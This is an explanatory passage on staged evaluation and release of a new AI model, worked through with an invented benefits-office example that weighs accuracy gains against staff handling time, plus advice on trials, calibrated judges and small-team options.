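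Averages can hide serious errors in a few cases, so the rule should also limit negative flips among critical cases. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The team needs enough critical cases to test, since finding no negative flips in 300 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%.

### A staged release

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to mark relevant passages in claimants' files and is considering a new one. The office wants more correct decisions, but it has a backlog and no spare staff, so it will accept at most one extra minute per claim. It will also accept no more than two negative flips in 300 urgent claims. These figures are invented.

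In the first stage, the team replays old cases. It runs both models on the urgent claims, where it finds one negative flip, and on 100 ordinary claims with known answers.

| 100 old claims | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages found, out of 1,000 | 750 | 900 |
| False alarms | 150 | 300 |
| F1 | 0.789 | 0.818 |
| Passages to check per claim | 9 | 12 |

If each passage takes 30 seconds to check, the new model adds 1.5 minutes per claim. The team continues because staff may make up that time by searching less for passages the model has missed, and a replay can't measure that saving.

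Replays also can't show how users will change their requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model's drafts are often excellent, so users start to bring it difficult requests. It succeeds on 70% of these, compared with 30% for the old model. Most of the new model's requests are now difficult, so its overall success rate in the second round is 72%, compared with 83% for the old model. An A/B test would therefore favour the old model, but a replay would favour the new one, which is the better answer here. The team would see why if it reported routine and difficult requests separately.

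In the second stage, the new model runs alongside the old one and processes every incoming claim, but staff see only the old model's output. This takes extra computing and puts no claimant at risk. It can reveal problems that don't show up in old files, such as a new type of form or slow responses on busy days, but the benefits office finds none.

The third stage is a small randomised trial. The office assigns 2,000 claims to each model, and a second adjudicator checks every decision without knowing which model was involved.

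| | Old model | New model | Change, with 95% margin | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90.0% | 92.5% | +2.5 points (±1.8) | Must rise |
| Minutes per claim | 20.0 | 21.7 | +1.7 (±0.6) | At most +1 |

Decisions improve, but handling time exceeds its limit, so the office does not release the model. Although F1 has risen, correct decisions per hour of staff time would fall from 2.70 to 2.56, and the same staff would decide about 8% fewer claims.

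Interviews with the adjudicators could explain the result. They might say they still search the whole file because they don't know what the new model misses. The team could then tell them the model's measured recall, or use a stricter threshold. If the model found 780 relevant passages with 150 false alarms at the stricter threshold, its F1 would be only 0.808, but staff would have just 9.3 passages to check per claim. The model would need a separate trial at that threshold.

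The office may also decide that its limit was wrong. The trial used about 57 extra hours to get 50 more decisions right, or about 68 minutes for each one. If a wrong decision usually leads to an appeal that takes a day, hiring more staff would be worth it. The office should set any new limit before the next trial, because changing it after seeing the results defeats its purpose.

If a model passes, the office can expand its use in steps. Nubank first gives a new version 1% to 5% of its traffic and watches satisfaction, errors and transfers to human staff. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks before release and in production, and investigating if the results differ.

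A score that predicts outcomes at first can later stop predicting them, especially if developers optimise for it. A team that releases high-scoring changes without trials may not notice, because it has no live results for them. Schultzberg simulated a case in which changes began to raise the offline score without helping users. About 31% of the untested releases were then harmful, although the rule for skipping trials was supposed to limit this to 10%. Trials of borderline changes revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Adding trials of a random 40% of the changes that would otherwise have been released untested raised this to 96%.

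### Who should define success

The people who do the work should help define success, because they know which errors take time to fix. The office also needs to hear from claimants or their advisers, because a wrong refusal may take an adjudicator half an hour to fix but leave the claimant without income for months. The manager responsible for the service should approve the final limits.

Teams learn more by watching people handle real cases, and asking what they do next when the model is wrong, than by asking them to label outputs as right or wrong. The Northeastern team did not learn that its users valued "irrelevant" articles until it discussed the threshold with them. A team can also turn people's accounts into measurements. If adjudicators say they reread files because they don't trust the model, the team can count how many unmarked pages they open.

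Nubank builds such explanations into its judges. Three operations analysts labelled each example, with the majority label as the answer key, and wrote down their reasons. A program then used these reasons to rewrite the judge's instructions. On a check of whether the assistant had used delivery data properly, the judge's agreement with the analysts rose from 58% to 73%, which still leaves it wrong on about a quarter of examples. Gupta and colleagues say that a few hundred good labels are enough for one such check.

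Managers should not use the same handling times to judge individual staff, because people who know that their speed affects their pay may check less carefully.

### Costs and options for small teams

This approach takes a lot of time and may eventually avoid few trials. Each experiment in Meta's study took seven days to give a result, and the company needed many of them before it could trust its score. In Schultzberg's main example, a team that runs trials on 40% of its otherwise untested releases avoids only about 14% of its trials altogether. Testing each change directly is simpler for an organisation that changes its model twice a year.

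A team without live traffic can still time people working with each model. If handling times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, about 64 cases with each model give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 minutes. Detecting a difference of 1 minute takes about 1,600 cases with each, so a small team can detect a large slowdown but not a small one. Having the same people use both models, in random order and on similar cases, reduces the number of cases needed.

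An evaluation can also combine a cheap score with a small number of expensive judgements. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated a language model's grades against expensive labels for 5% of the examples. On 4,961 prompts and five systems, this method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Confidence intervals based on the uncalibrated grades never contained the right value. A small office could use as its label the number of minutes an experienced member of staff needs to correct a draft. The result would still be a prediction, because nobody would have used the drafts in real work.

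Google advises developers to connect model scores with business results through early user testing. Testing with even five or six users can show that a model marks passages in a form they can't use, or that an error the team thought trivial takes an hour to fix. Five or six users are too few to estimate an average, but the team can correct its estimates of how serious each error is before it calculates another score.
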